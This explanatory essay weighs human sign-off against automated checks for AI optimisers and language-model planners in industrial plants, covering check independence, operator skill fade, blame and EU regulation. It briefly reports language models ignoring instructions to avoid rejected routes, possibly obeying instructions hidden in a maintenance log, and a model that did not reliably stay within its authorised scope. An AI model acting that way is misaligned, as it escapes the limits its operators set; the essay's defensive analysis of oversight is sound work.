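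Delay was part of the problem. Decisions on the physical equipment took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds. The heaters kept changing temperature in the meantime, so the model was working from old readings. On the twin, Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated heaters while the model produced its answer, which isn't possible in a real plant.

The models also made poor physical predictions. In one example, a model ignored heat losses, and in another comparison, the predicted temperature was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. A check that relied on the same prediction would have had the same error.

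Neither test included the promised fallback. When the retries ran out, the software used the last route in the first test and the best available heater settings in the second. In a plant, going ahead with options that had failed the check would defeat its purpose.

### Fault recovery in two simulated plants

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the design that relies less on language models. The models plan the recovery and choose the actions, while conventional software detects the faults and tests the simulated results against fixed rules. A database supplies the models with facts about the plant's equipment, operating modes and limits.

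The tests covered a simulated mixing unit with four tanks and a simulated chemical reactor:

| Simulated plant | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | 60 of 60 runs | 51 of 60 runs |
| Reactor | 28 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

The paper lists only five mixing faults with ten runs each, leaving ten of the 60 runs unexplained. Even with 60 successes in 60 runs, the true failure rate could be almost 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

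In the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the plan needed. Its mistakes were extra actions, such as starting the main pump when that pump was faulty. Nine of the ten runs with this fault needed a correction, and retries fixed four of them. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck almost closed, GPT-4o-mini failed in six of ten runs, and retries fixed none. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded every time, usually after about two retries.

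Vyas and colleagues conclude that retries correct transient errors but not systematic ones. Retries can also be dangerous if the check is imperfect. Suppose a planner produces only bad proposals for a particular fault, and the check misses 10 per cent of them at random. After one attempt and five retries, the chance that at least one has passed the check is 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶). A plant should therefore stop retrying early when a planner keeps making the same kind of mistake, as the tutorial also suggests.

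The success rates describe the planner and the check together. In the reactor tests, a run counted as a failure whenever the fallback had to take over, even if the plant kept running. The results therefore don't show how many bad proposals the check would miss in a real plant. The tests also gave the planner the correct fault and assumed the twin represented the plant well. Engineers can use a twin to test recovery only from faults they have already modelled.

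### What an 88 per cent success rate means

Xia's dissertation reports that software planned production for 50 distinct tasks and that 88 per cent of the plans succeeded. The figure comes from *Towards autonomous system* (Xia, Shenoy and colleagues, 2023), which instead describes 50 samples generated for one example agent. If the 2023 paper's description is right, the result shows how consistently the software handled that example, not how well it handles 50 different tasks. The model, text-davinci-003, is several generations old, so newer ones may do much better.

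Of the 50 plans, 48 ran without error, 44 made the right product and only three used as few steps as possible. If every plan that made the right product also ran without error, four plans ran without error but made the wrong product. A check that tested only whether the equipment could carry out a plan would then have stopped two of the six bad plans.

At the same rate, a factory with 100 orders a day would get 12 bad plans, and its machines would carry out eight of them without any error message. To find those eight, a check would have to compare the planned steps with the customer's order. In the recipe example, human approval was worthwhile if more than one proposal in 500 was bad. An automated check would have to stop more than 98 per cent of all bad plans to reduce their share among accepted plans to one in 500.

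The success rate is also uncertain because it is based on only fifty samples. If the samples were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 94 per cent. Xia treats the systems as assistants whose decisions people should review, and doesn't claim they are ready to run a safety-critical plant alone.

### Simulated, laboratory and live evidence

The evidence becomes thinner as the setting becomes more realistic:

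| Setting | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract maps | Vyas and Mercangöz | OpenAI models always found a valid route within five retries |
| Simulated plants | Vyas and colleagues | 77 to 100% success, depending on model and plant |
| Laboratory heaters | Vyas and Mercangöz | Worse temperature control than a PID controller |
| Laboratory production system | Xia | 88% of plans succeeded; 41% correct commands in exceptions for GPT-4o before further training |
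| Live plants | Google's data centres and the Yokkaichi column | Energy savings behind limits and interlocks |

The live systems did not use language models to plan, and their operators did not publish how many bad actions the checks stopped. None of these sources reports the share of bad proposals that get past the check, which is the figure a plant most needs.

A plant can partly measure how often an automated check stops bad decisions. Engineers can test the software on thousands of planted errors in one night, which they could not do with an operator. If the check stops all of 3,000 varied bad proposals, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about one in 1,000 errors like the ones they planted.

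### When two checks miss the same mistake

If two checks each miss 10 per cent of bad proposals and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each check's misses come from one shared cause, such as a faulty sensor that both rely on, that cause alone lets 5 per cent of bad proposals past both.

If m is the miss rate of each check and β the share of misses with a common cause, the two together miss about

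β × m + ((1 − β) × m)².

| Share of misses from a common cause | Bad proposals that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| All | 10% |

A third check hardly helps if it uses the same faulty sensor, because the shared 5 per cent still gets through. If it had its own sensor and the same miss rate, it would reduce the total to about 0.5 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies when an operator backs up an automated check. Suppose that, out of 1,000 bad proposals, the check misses 10 per cent and the operator would miss 40 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, 40 proposals would pass both. Now suppose the overall miss rates are the same, but 50 of the proposals are bad because of a faulty analyser, and the check and the operator both use only its reading. Both miss all 50. About 18 of the other 950 also pass both, for a total of 68. Adding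 the operator then reduces the misses from 100 to 68, rather than to 40.

If the operator can compare the analyser's reading with temperatures from separate sensors, and stops 60 per cent of those 50 as well, the total returns to about 40. Giving the operator a different source of information can therefore matter more than requiring a second approval.

### Buncefield, Stuxnet and Triton

Two failed safeguards led to the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in southern England on 11 December 2005. The level gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol. The alarms relied on the gauge's reading, so they did not sound as the level rose. An independent high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it also failed.

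Petrol overflowed and formed a large cloud of vapour, which exploded and injured 43 people. Investigators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but nobody had fitted one because the people responsible didn't know what the padlock was for.

The switch had its own sensor, so a single faulty reading did not defeat both safeguards. The problem was that people at the depot tolerated one defective device and did not understand the other. An operator asked to approve further filling would have seen the same stuck level on the screen.

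An attacker can deliberately make human approval and automated checks fail for the same reason. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while operators saw normal readings. A human approver or an automated check that relied on those readings would have missed the change.

Separate safety equipment would help against false readings, but attackers can target that too. In 2017 intruders installed malware, later named Triton, on the controllers of a safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down, which led to the attack being discovered. A more successful attack could have left the plant running without its last automatic protection.

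### Safeguards for an automated evaluation

The most valuable safeguard is to make the check independent of the system it checks. On the isobutane column, the check could estimate purity from the column's temperatures and reject a cut whenever the estimate disagreed with the analyser. It should run on a separate computer with separate passwords, and the engineers who write it should not just copy the optimiser's model. They also need to test the sensor, the logic and the valve together, then confirm that everything is back in service.

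The optimiser must not be able to change its own limits, so engineers can store them in the control system and give it read-only access. An instruction to a language model is a weaker barrier. In the route-finding test by Vyas and Mercangöz, models often ignored instructions to avoid rejected routes, and a model may also follow a conflicting instruction hidden in a maintenance log. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues does not let the language model carry out actions and sends every proposal through an external check.

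A rate limit gives slower checks time to work. Suppose the column starts at a purity reading of 97.0 per cent, the analyser may read half a point too high, and the specification is 95.5. The optimiser can then lower the set point by one point before the product might fail. If a laboratory test takes up to five hours to reveal the error, the plant should allow cuts of no more than 0.2 points an hour. This limit would block the three cuts of 0.4 points within ten minutes.

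Rollback restores previous settings, such as a set point, when something goes wrong, but it can't purify butane that the column has already made. The plant can send new product to a holding tank until the laboratory confirms its purity, so that impure butane isn't delivered to a customer.

Drift monitoring compares the optimiser's predictions with what later happens. If the average error shifts by half a standard deviation, about 36 independent readings are enough to detect it with a three-standard-deviation limit. At one reading every five minutes, that takes three hours. A shift half as large takes 144 readings, or twelve hours. The comparison also needs some laboratory results, because predictions and measurements that share a faulty analyser can agree and both be wrong.

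The tutorial also recommends keeping the language model at a fixed version, recording that version with every decision, and replaying known faults on any new version before accepting it. The record should also include the information the model received, its proposal, the check's result and the outcome, so that engineers can trace a mistake to its source.

When the check rejects every proposal, conventional control should take over. The simulated reactor needed this fallback in 2 of 30 runs with the better model and 7 of 30 with the weaker one, often enough that plants should plan for it. The fallback should not depend on the optimiser's computer or on the sensor whose failure triggered the switch. Engineers should also test it with faults present, because a controller that runs a column well in normal operation may not do so when a cooling valve is stuck almost closed.

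## Whether operators can take over after they stop deciding

If an automated check rejects every proposal and the fallback controls can't cope, a person has to run the plant. At Yokkaichi, an operator who stops the AI goes back to setting two valves by hand, which she may not have done for months. Supporters of human approval say that approving proposals keeps her ready for this, but that depends on what she practises when she approves one.

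### Bainbridge's ironies

This worry is much older than current AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process plant can make the problems with its operators worse instead of removing them.

Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much of the operators' work as they can. The operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary mix and include some of the hardest, such as diagnosing a fault and stabilizing a process that the automatic controls can no longer keep steady.

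Automation also removes the practice that these tasks require. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner. But something has already gone wrong by the time she takes over, so she needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual. If the process then swings, she can't easily tell whether the fault or her own correction caused it.

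Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often, and Bainbridge doubted that they would understand or remember much classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need a current picture of the process. Bainbridge reported that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over at once has to act on very little information.

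The operator has to watch for rare events. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms can detect the events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

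Bainbridge's argument also applies to sign-off. Plants use computers because computers can weigh more factors than people can, and do it faster. The operator therefore can't verify the computer's decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Good automation gives operators less practice at taking over. A hypothetical plant with five crews needs 20 manual takeovers a year, or four per crew. If better software cuts the total to one every two years, each crew handles one every ten years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

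Automation still leaves some tasks to people. *Human-in-the-Loop* (Lantu and Lestari, 2026) reviews 134 publications on people in highly automated manufacturing, with attention to "dark" factories that run with nobody on the floor. It describes people moving from operating machines to supervising them and handling exceptions. It also finds that few studies apply retraining strategies to factories designed for minimal human involvement.

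### Experiments on taking over

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field, and then had it fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from actively working things out to passively taking them in.

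Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, consider an operator who accepts or rejects a computer's actions to be out of the loop, because the operator no longer controls the process directly. That operator is still in the loop in terms of authority, so an operator can have full authority over a process and still get no practice in running it.

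In the experiment, 30 students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before they reached the centre. Each of ten levels of automation divided the work differently between student and computer. In some ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times, and each time the student had to work by hand for a minute.

Students recovered better when they had been carrying out actions themselves. They did worse when they had been queuing boxes for the computer to handle later. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to the students thinking about future tasks instead of the system's current state. An operator who approves a long list of overnight proposals in one sitting may have the same difficulty.

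However, students were more aware of the state of the task when the computer chose the strategy or helped to choose it. They better understood which boxes mattered and how far they had got. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the lighter workload. The arrangement that keeps someone best informed may therefore not be the one that best prepares them to take over.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, came closer to testing sign-off. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and to deal with its faults. The students then worked through five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the three between, one group continued by hand and the others had help:

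| Help from the software | What the student still did | Average time to identify a fault | Fault management by hand, last block against first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Planned the response and carried it out | 28.3 seconds | Considerably better |
| Diagnosis and a list of actions | Carried out the actions | 28.5 seconds | Considerably better |
| Diagnosis, plan and execution | Confirmed | 20.9 seconds | Slightly worse |

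Manzey and colleagues measured fault management by how long the oxygen level stayed outside its target range. The students who only confirmed were fastest while the software worked, but they were the only group with software help that didn't improve at doing the job by hand. The researchers call the evidence for this effect weak. It reached statistical significance when they combined the other two groups, and the groups did not differ in how many faults they diagnosed correctly.

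The students had also learned the task only the day before. Those who confirmed plans for two hours missed practice that the others got, which isn't the same as losing a skill built up over years. The result applies better to a new recruit who learns the job by approving proposals than to a veteran.

### The lumberjack effect

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared higher and lower degrees of automation. Its main finding was that automation improves performance while it works, but people perform worse after a failure when the degree of automation is higher. This became known as the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

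The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Without ties,

τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and D the number in opposite orders. If performance falls at each step through three degrees of automation, all three pairs disagree and τ is −1. The averages were:

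| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Of the nine experiments on failure, five found worse performance with more automation, three found practically no effect and one found an improvement. Rankings show only the order of results, not the size of the differences, so the weak effect that Manzey and colleagues found counts as −0.82.

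The pattern was much stronger when the software went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of help, the average was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Only two of the six, including the life-support experiment, measured manual performance after a failure, so the averages are weaker evidence for letting operators choose than they seem.

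Jamieson and Skraaning object that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex workplaces, since only four of its 18 experiments included anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a failure, and the degree of automation made no difference. Jamieson and Skraaning add results from licensed nuclear operators, who handled complex scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator with four degrees of automated procedures. More automation improved situation awareness and did not change routine performance or workload. Jamieson and Skraaning list no result for taking over by hand.

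Jamieson and Skraaning later made their case in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear study had not properly tested the trade-off. The meta-analysts accept that they had too few studies of professionals in realistic settings. Others, such as Johnson (2025), still treat the trade-off as clear.

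The effect is therefore reasonably well supported for students doing laboratory tasks but largely untested for plant operators after a failure. A plant can't use the averages from the meta-analysis to predict how much worse its own operators would do, though Bainbridge's argument doesn't depend on the meta-analysis.

### Approving, choosing and operating by hand

The three roles give an operator different kinds of practice. On the isobutane column, they might look like this:

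| Role | What the operator does | What she practises |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | Accepts or rejects a purity set point of 96.6 per cent | Judging whether a proposed value is acceptable |
| Choosing | Compares 96.6, 96.8 and 97.0 per cent and picks one | Weighing consequences, though only for the options on the screen |
| Operating by hand | Adjusts the steam and the returned liquid herself | Predicting the column's response, and timing and sizing her corrections |

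Only the last role exercises the manual skills an operator would need to take over. Bainbridge thought people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in being "intelligent". In the life-support experiment, students who carried out a list of recommended actions improved even though they had not chosen the actions. This suggests doing the work matters at least as much as choosing it, but one experiment with about 14 students in each group can't settle the question.

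Approving keeps an operator informed only if she studies the process first, and even a detailed log may not show whether she has. In the life-support experiment, 18 students accepted a wrong diagnosis from the software. Eleven of them had opened every reading needed to detect the error, so a log of what they opened would have shown a thorough check. But they had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error.

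At best, approving proposals therefore keeps operators somewhat aware of the process, but it doesn't maintain their ability to run it. A plant may have good reasons to require sign-off for a product release or a start-up, but it shouldn't count that sign-off as training for taking over.

### Retirement, safe stops and simulators

Supporters of automation reply that experienced operators are leaving anyway. Yokogawa, for example, gives the skills shortage as a reason to automate. Bainbridge had already described a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Supporters are right that keeping sign-offs won't keep those skills in the plant. But retirement also removes the people who could take over when the automation fails, so a plant that automates for this reason needs either new operators with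 real practice or a design that doesn't need operators to take over.

A plant that can reach a safe state without help answers most of Bainbridge's objections. She recommends automatic shutdown herself where it is simple and cheap. For other processes, her advice depends on how fast a failure develops:

| Time available | What Bainbridge recommends |
|---|---|
| A few seconds | A reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the plant can't accept the consequences of failure, it should not be built |
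| Longer, but too short to work out what is happening | Manual responses practised until they are automatic, with software taking any steps that one person has no time for |
| Several minutes in which the process can look after itself | An operator who works out what is happening and shuts the process down by hand |

Practice matters most in slower failures. The fastest ones come without warning, so even an operator who had been running the process by hand all morning could not help.

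The reply fails where stopping doesn't make the system safe. An aircraft can't stop in the air. A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, as at Fukushima Daini. Letting a glass furnace go cold can ruin it. Even after a successful shutdown, someone has to find the fault and restart the unit, and plants often leave the start-up to people.

Simulators can supply much of the missing practice. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Still pictures of a control panel can train operators to recognise only faults that are visible once the readings have settled. Training them to recognise faults that appear as changes over time requires a simulator that shows the readings changing.

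No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and engineers may not know how the plant would behave during a fault they can imagine but have never seen. Bainbridge therefore wants training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence that the instructions lack.

### Manual running and drills

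Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, since operators who have kept their skills know they can take over.

Suppose operators practise by running a column by hand for half an hour on each of two daily shifts, which wastes €10 of steam per hour. The practice then costs €3,650 a year. If they need to take over once in five years, and a failed takeover costs €1 million, the practice pays for itself if it lowers the chance of failure by about 1.8 percentage points (3,650 ÷ 200,000). The plant should schedule the practice for a steady period, leave the interlocks on and let the software take back control if a reading approaches its limit.

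Half an hour of practice in calm conditions won't teach operators to handle a stuck valve, so simulator drills have to cover such faults. The drills can also include the loss of equipment that operators rely on. Bainbridge warns that people used to computer-generated displays may struggle when those displays fail in an emergency, and she supports wiring the most important readings directly to separate instruments.

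In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge advises against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Approvers could also lose trust in the system if a plant tests them with planted errors. Telling them afterwards which errors were tests should limit that loss of trust.

### Warning before a handover

Automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot didn't notice the failure. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it just above the Pacific.

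The same can happen in a reactor. In a hypothetical example, the cooling begins to fail at 10:00, and without intervention the reactor will pass its temperature limit at 10:40. The controller keeps opening the cooling valve further, so the temperature looks normal until an alarm sounds at 10:30. The operator then has 10 minutes, but she needs 15 to understand the problem and 5 to act.

A second alarm monitors the valve instead of the temperature. It sounds at 10:12, when the valve opens further than usual for the reactor's load, and gives the operator 28 minutes to respond. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems check for unusual movements in what they control, as this alarm does. She also recommends that automation fail obviously, because a gradual decline is hard to notice.

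The valve alarm works only if the operator uses the time it gives her. The message should therefore include what the controller has been doing and for how long, so that she doesn't have to work this out herself.

### Staffing for the bad day

Automation lets one person look after more equipment, which saves labour until several units need attention at once. Suppose watching a column takes 5 minutes an hour and running it by hand takes 30. One operator can watch six columns with 30 minutes of work an hour. If the computer that optimises all six fails and they can't run automatically without it, running them by hand takes three hours of work every hour, enough to occupy three people full-time.

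The plant could keep three operators on every shift and use the quiet hours for drills and manual running. It could call in two colleagues, but if they take 45 minutes to arrive, the columns must hold steady for that long. Or it could design four of the columns to shut down by themselves and leave the operator with the two she can run alone. The operator could also call a supervisor, but Bainbridge points out that a supervisor who has not used his skills can't take over any better than she can.

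## Who is responsible, and which decisions the law reserves for people

If an operator takes over a failing column and the takeover goes badly, investigators will probably question her first. Supporters of human approval argue that sign-off settles in advance who is responsible for a decision and gives that person a reason to examine it.

This works for a quality manager who has half an hour, a laboratory report and the power to hold a batch. It works less well for the operator of the isobutane column, who handles 144 proposals in a shift and may see only a faulty analyser's reading. Her signature on a set point does not prove that she could have known it was wrong.

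### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island, misled by their instruments, made the accident worse. But managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite repeated blockages in a filter, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

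Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Under its certification, the autopilot worked correctly because it gave the pilots the specified time to take over, so only the pilots could be at fault. A US aviation regulation likewise makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, even when computers do most of the flying.

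Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability, and a few well-known accidents can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed. In one of the cases, the manufacturer was blamed instead of the technician, after a software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The technician could not see the malfunction, and investigators had worked for months before the press reported it. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident. An operator who approves a proposal without knowing about the faulty sensor would be in a similar position to the technician, but her signature would make her easier to blame.

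The courts have since decided another of Elish's cases. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The driver was partly at fault because she had been looking away from the road, but she had no say in how Uber set up the car.

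### Responsibility for the limits and the release

Supporters of automated evaluation reply that responsibility can rest with the people who set the limits and release the system for use. On the isobutane column, a process engineer would sign for the operating envelope and the half-point limit on each step. An instrument engineer would be responsible for the analyser, and the plant manager would sign the release. All three could spend days on their decisions, whereas the operator has a minute or less.

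If impure butane reaches a customer, sign-off records show which operator accepted the last reduction in purity, while records of automated evaluation show which engineer left a second purity measurement out of the check and which manager released the check without it. The engineer and manager had more power than the operator to prevent the mistake.

Elish cites Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that each can blame someone else. A plant can reduce this problem by naming one owner for each limit and one for the release. But the engineer can also become a crumple zone, blamed for a failure he had little power to prevent, for example if he asked for a second analyser and his manager refused to pay for it. The plant should therefore record refused requests as well as signatures.

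### What oversight means in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as the risk requires, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
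- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, companies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

An operator on the loop can therefore meet the Act's oversight requirements for industrial systems without approving each decision, if she understands the system and can stop it. Article 14 requires sign-off only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The legislators could have required similar approval for industrial systems but did not.

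Most industrial AI is not high-risk under the Act. Annex III lists AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but it does not list refineries or chemical plants. AI can also count as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent assessment under other EU rules, as some pressure equipment does.

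The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Systems on the market before those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The rule goes by when the first unit of a design was sold, so a gas company could buy a new unit in 2029 that is exempt from the new requirements because its design was first sold in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

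The European Union also changed the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or automation, counts only if its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that schedules a water company's pumps to save electricity might therefore count, because a bad schedule could lower the pressure enough for contaminated groundwater to enter the pipes. The company might answer that a separate low-pressure control would prevent this. The amended articles don't specify whether such protection should be taken into account, so regulators or courts may have to decide.

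### Machines that learn or move by themselves

AI in machinery could have fallen under both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023. According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus resolves this overlap by moving machinery out of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the part of the AI Act that includes Article 14, so human oversight will still apply, though its form depends on the Commission's wording.

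The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and has rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that machine learning can change after sale. An independent body must assess any safety function that relies on such behaviour. The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. People must be able to correct the machine at any time, and the manufacturer must provide for recording data on the machine's safety-related decisions.

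Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless trucks in a warehouse, need, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information from the machine, stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor does not approve each route.

### Who pays when the software is defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts also consider its ability to keep learning after sale.

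The directive compensates people, not companies, and excludes property used only for professional purposes. A company could not use it to recover the cost of a ruined batch, but an injured worker or neighbour could claim.

An operator's approval can affect such a claim. Suppose she approves a proposal from defective software, and the resulting leak injures a colleague. Under the directive, her approval does not reduce what the supplier owes the colleague, although national law may let the supplier recover part of the money from others. If the leak injures the operator herself, a court may reduce her compensation if it finds that she was also at fault in approving the proposal.

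### How a batch of medicine reaches the market

Under EU law, a manufacturer can release a batch of medicine only after a person certifies that it meets the law and the terms of the medicine's authorisation. This person, called a Qualified Person, must have legally defined training and experience. The detailed rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) let the Qualified Person rely on checks by others and on the company's quality system. They also require any software that records the certification to accept it only from a Qualified Person, with an electronic signature.

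Much of the work behind the signature can be automated. In real-time release testing, measurements taken during production replace some tests of the finished product. Process data can be better evidence than those tests. If 1 per cent of the vials in a batch are contaminated, a sterility test on 20 vials has only an 18 per cent chance of including a contaminated one (1 − 0.99²⁰). For products sterilised in their final container, a complete record of temperature and time can therefore replace the sterility test, if the regulator has approved this.

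Review by exception automates much of the paperwork. In an invented example, checking all 2,000 entries in a batch record at ten seconds each takes more than five and a half hours. Software compares every entry with its limits and finds 12 exceptions, which a reviewer can investigate in an hour at five minutes each. Because a wrong limit would affect every batch, the company has to test the rules that define an exception and control any change to them.

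| Step | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Test quality | Use production measurements instead of some final tests | Approve the method in advance |
| Review the record | Compare entries with limits and list exceptions | Investigate exceptions |
| Certify the batch | Collect the evidence and block certification while an exception is open | A Qualified Person signs |

The Qualified Person judges whether the evidence justifies release, without personally checking every measurement. This is similar to dividing authority by risk, except that the law requires the Qualified Person's final signature however good the software becomes.

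### The EU's draft rules on AI in medicines

The EU is preparing rules on AI in the manufacture of medicines. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted them with PIC/S, an association of medicines regulators. The July 2025 draft, *Annex 22*, covers machine learning in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models in these uses must not learn during operation and must always give the same output for the same input. The draft limits generative AI, including large language models, to non-critical uses, where qualified staff must ensure that the output is suitable.

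The draft does not require a person to approve every output of a permitted model. It deals with human review mainly where a model supports a human decision and the company has therefore tested the model less thoroughly. The company must then monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any manual process. A person may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

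A well-tested model could therefore reject damaged vials by itself, provided it performed at least as well as the process it replaces. If inspectors catch 80 of 100 planted defects, a model that catches 75 would not qualify. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured how often their people make mistakes.

The draft may change. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing its exclusion of generative and adaptive AI. The agency held a workshop on possible safeguards in summer 2026. On 11 August, Drapeau found no final text in the EU's GMP rules. The agency aimed to deliver one to the Commission in the fourth quarter.

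Drapeau argues that a model can do part of the work but only a person can sign for it, whatever the final text allows. He also suggests approving a reviewer for a particular system, version and task, instead of treating "trained in AI" as a lasting qualification. When a supplier updates the model, the company would have to reassess the reviewer too. Automation bias remains a problem, so he would test whether reviewers can find specific errors, such as an altered fact, under realistic time pressure.

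### An AI agent and a missing quality review

The United States has no Qualified Person, but a manufacturer's quality control unit must approve or reject each batch. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration to a small drug maker in Michigan, applies that duty to the use of AI. The company had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. It had also sold medicines without validating its manufacturing process, and told inspectors that the AI had never mentioned this requirement.

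If the company resumes production and uses AI to meet its manufacturing obligations, an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The industry blogger Hubmayr argues in *What You're Not Told by AI* that the case confirms that a quality unit can't delegate its accountability to an algorithm.

The case offers little guidance on automated production control. The company had used AI to write documents, and the FDA found insects and filth in the factory, untested ingredients, and batch records that nobody had reviewed before release. A warning letter to one company is also not a general regulation. But manufacturers who took the letter's instruction literally would have to require human sign-off on AI recommendations that a tested automatic check could handle.

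### Authorising changes in a hazardous plant

US workplace safety rules for processes that contain large amounts of dangerous chemicals, 29 CFR 1910.119, require companies to follow a written procedure when making changes. Before a change, the company must consider the technical basis for it, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. Replacing a part with one that meets the same design specification does not count as a change.

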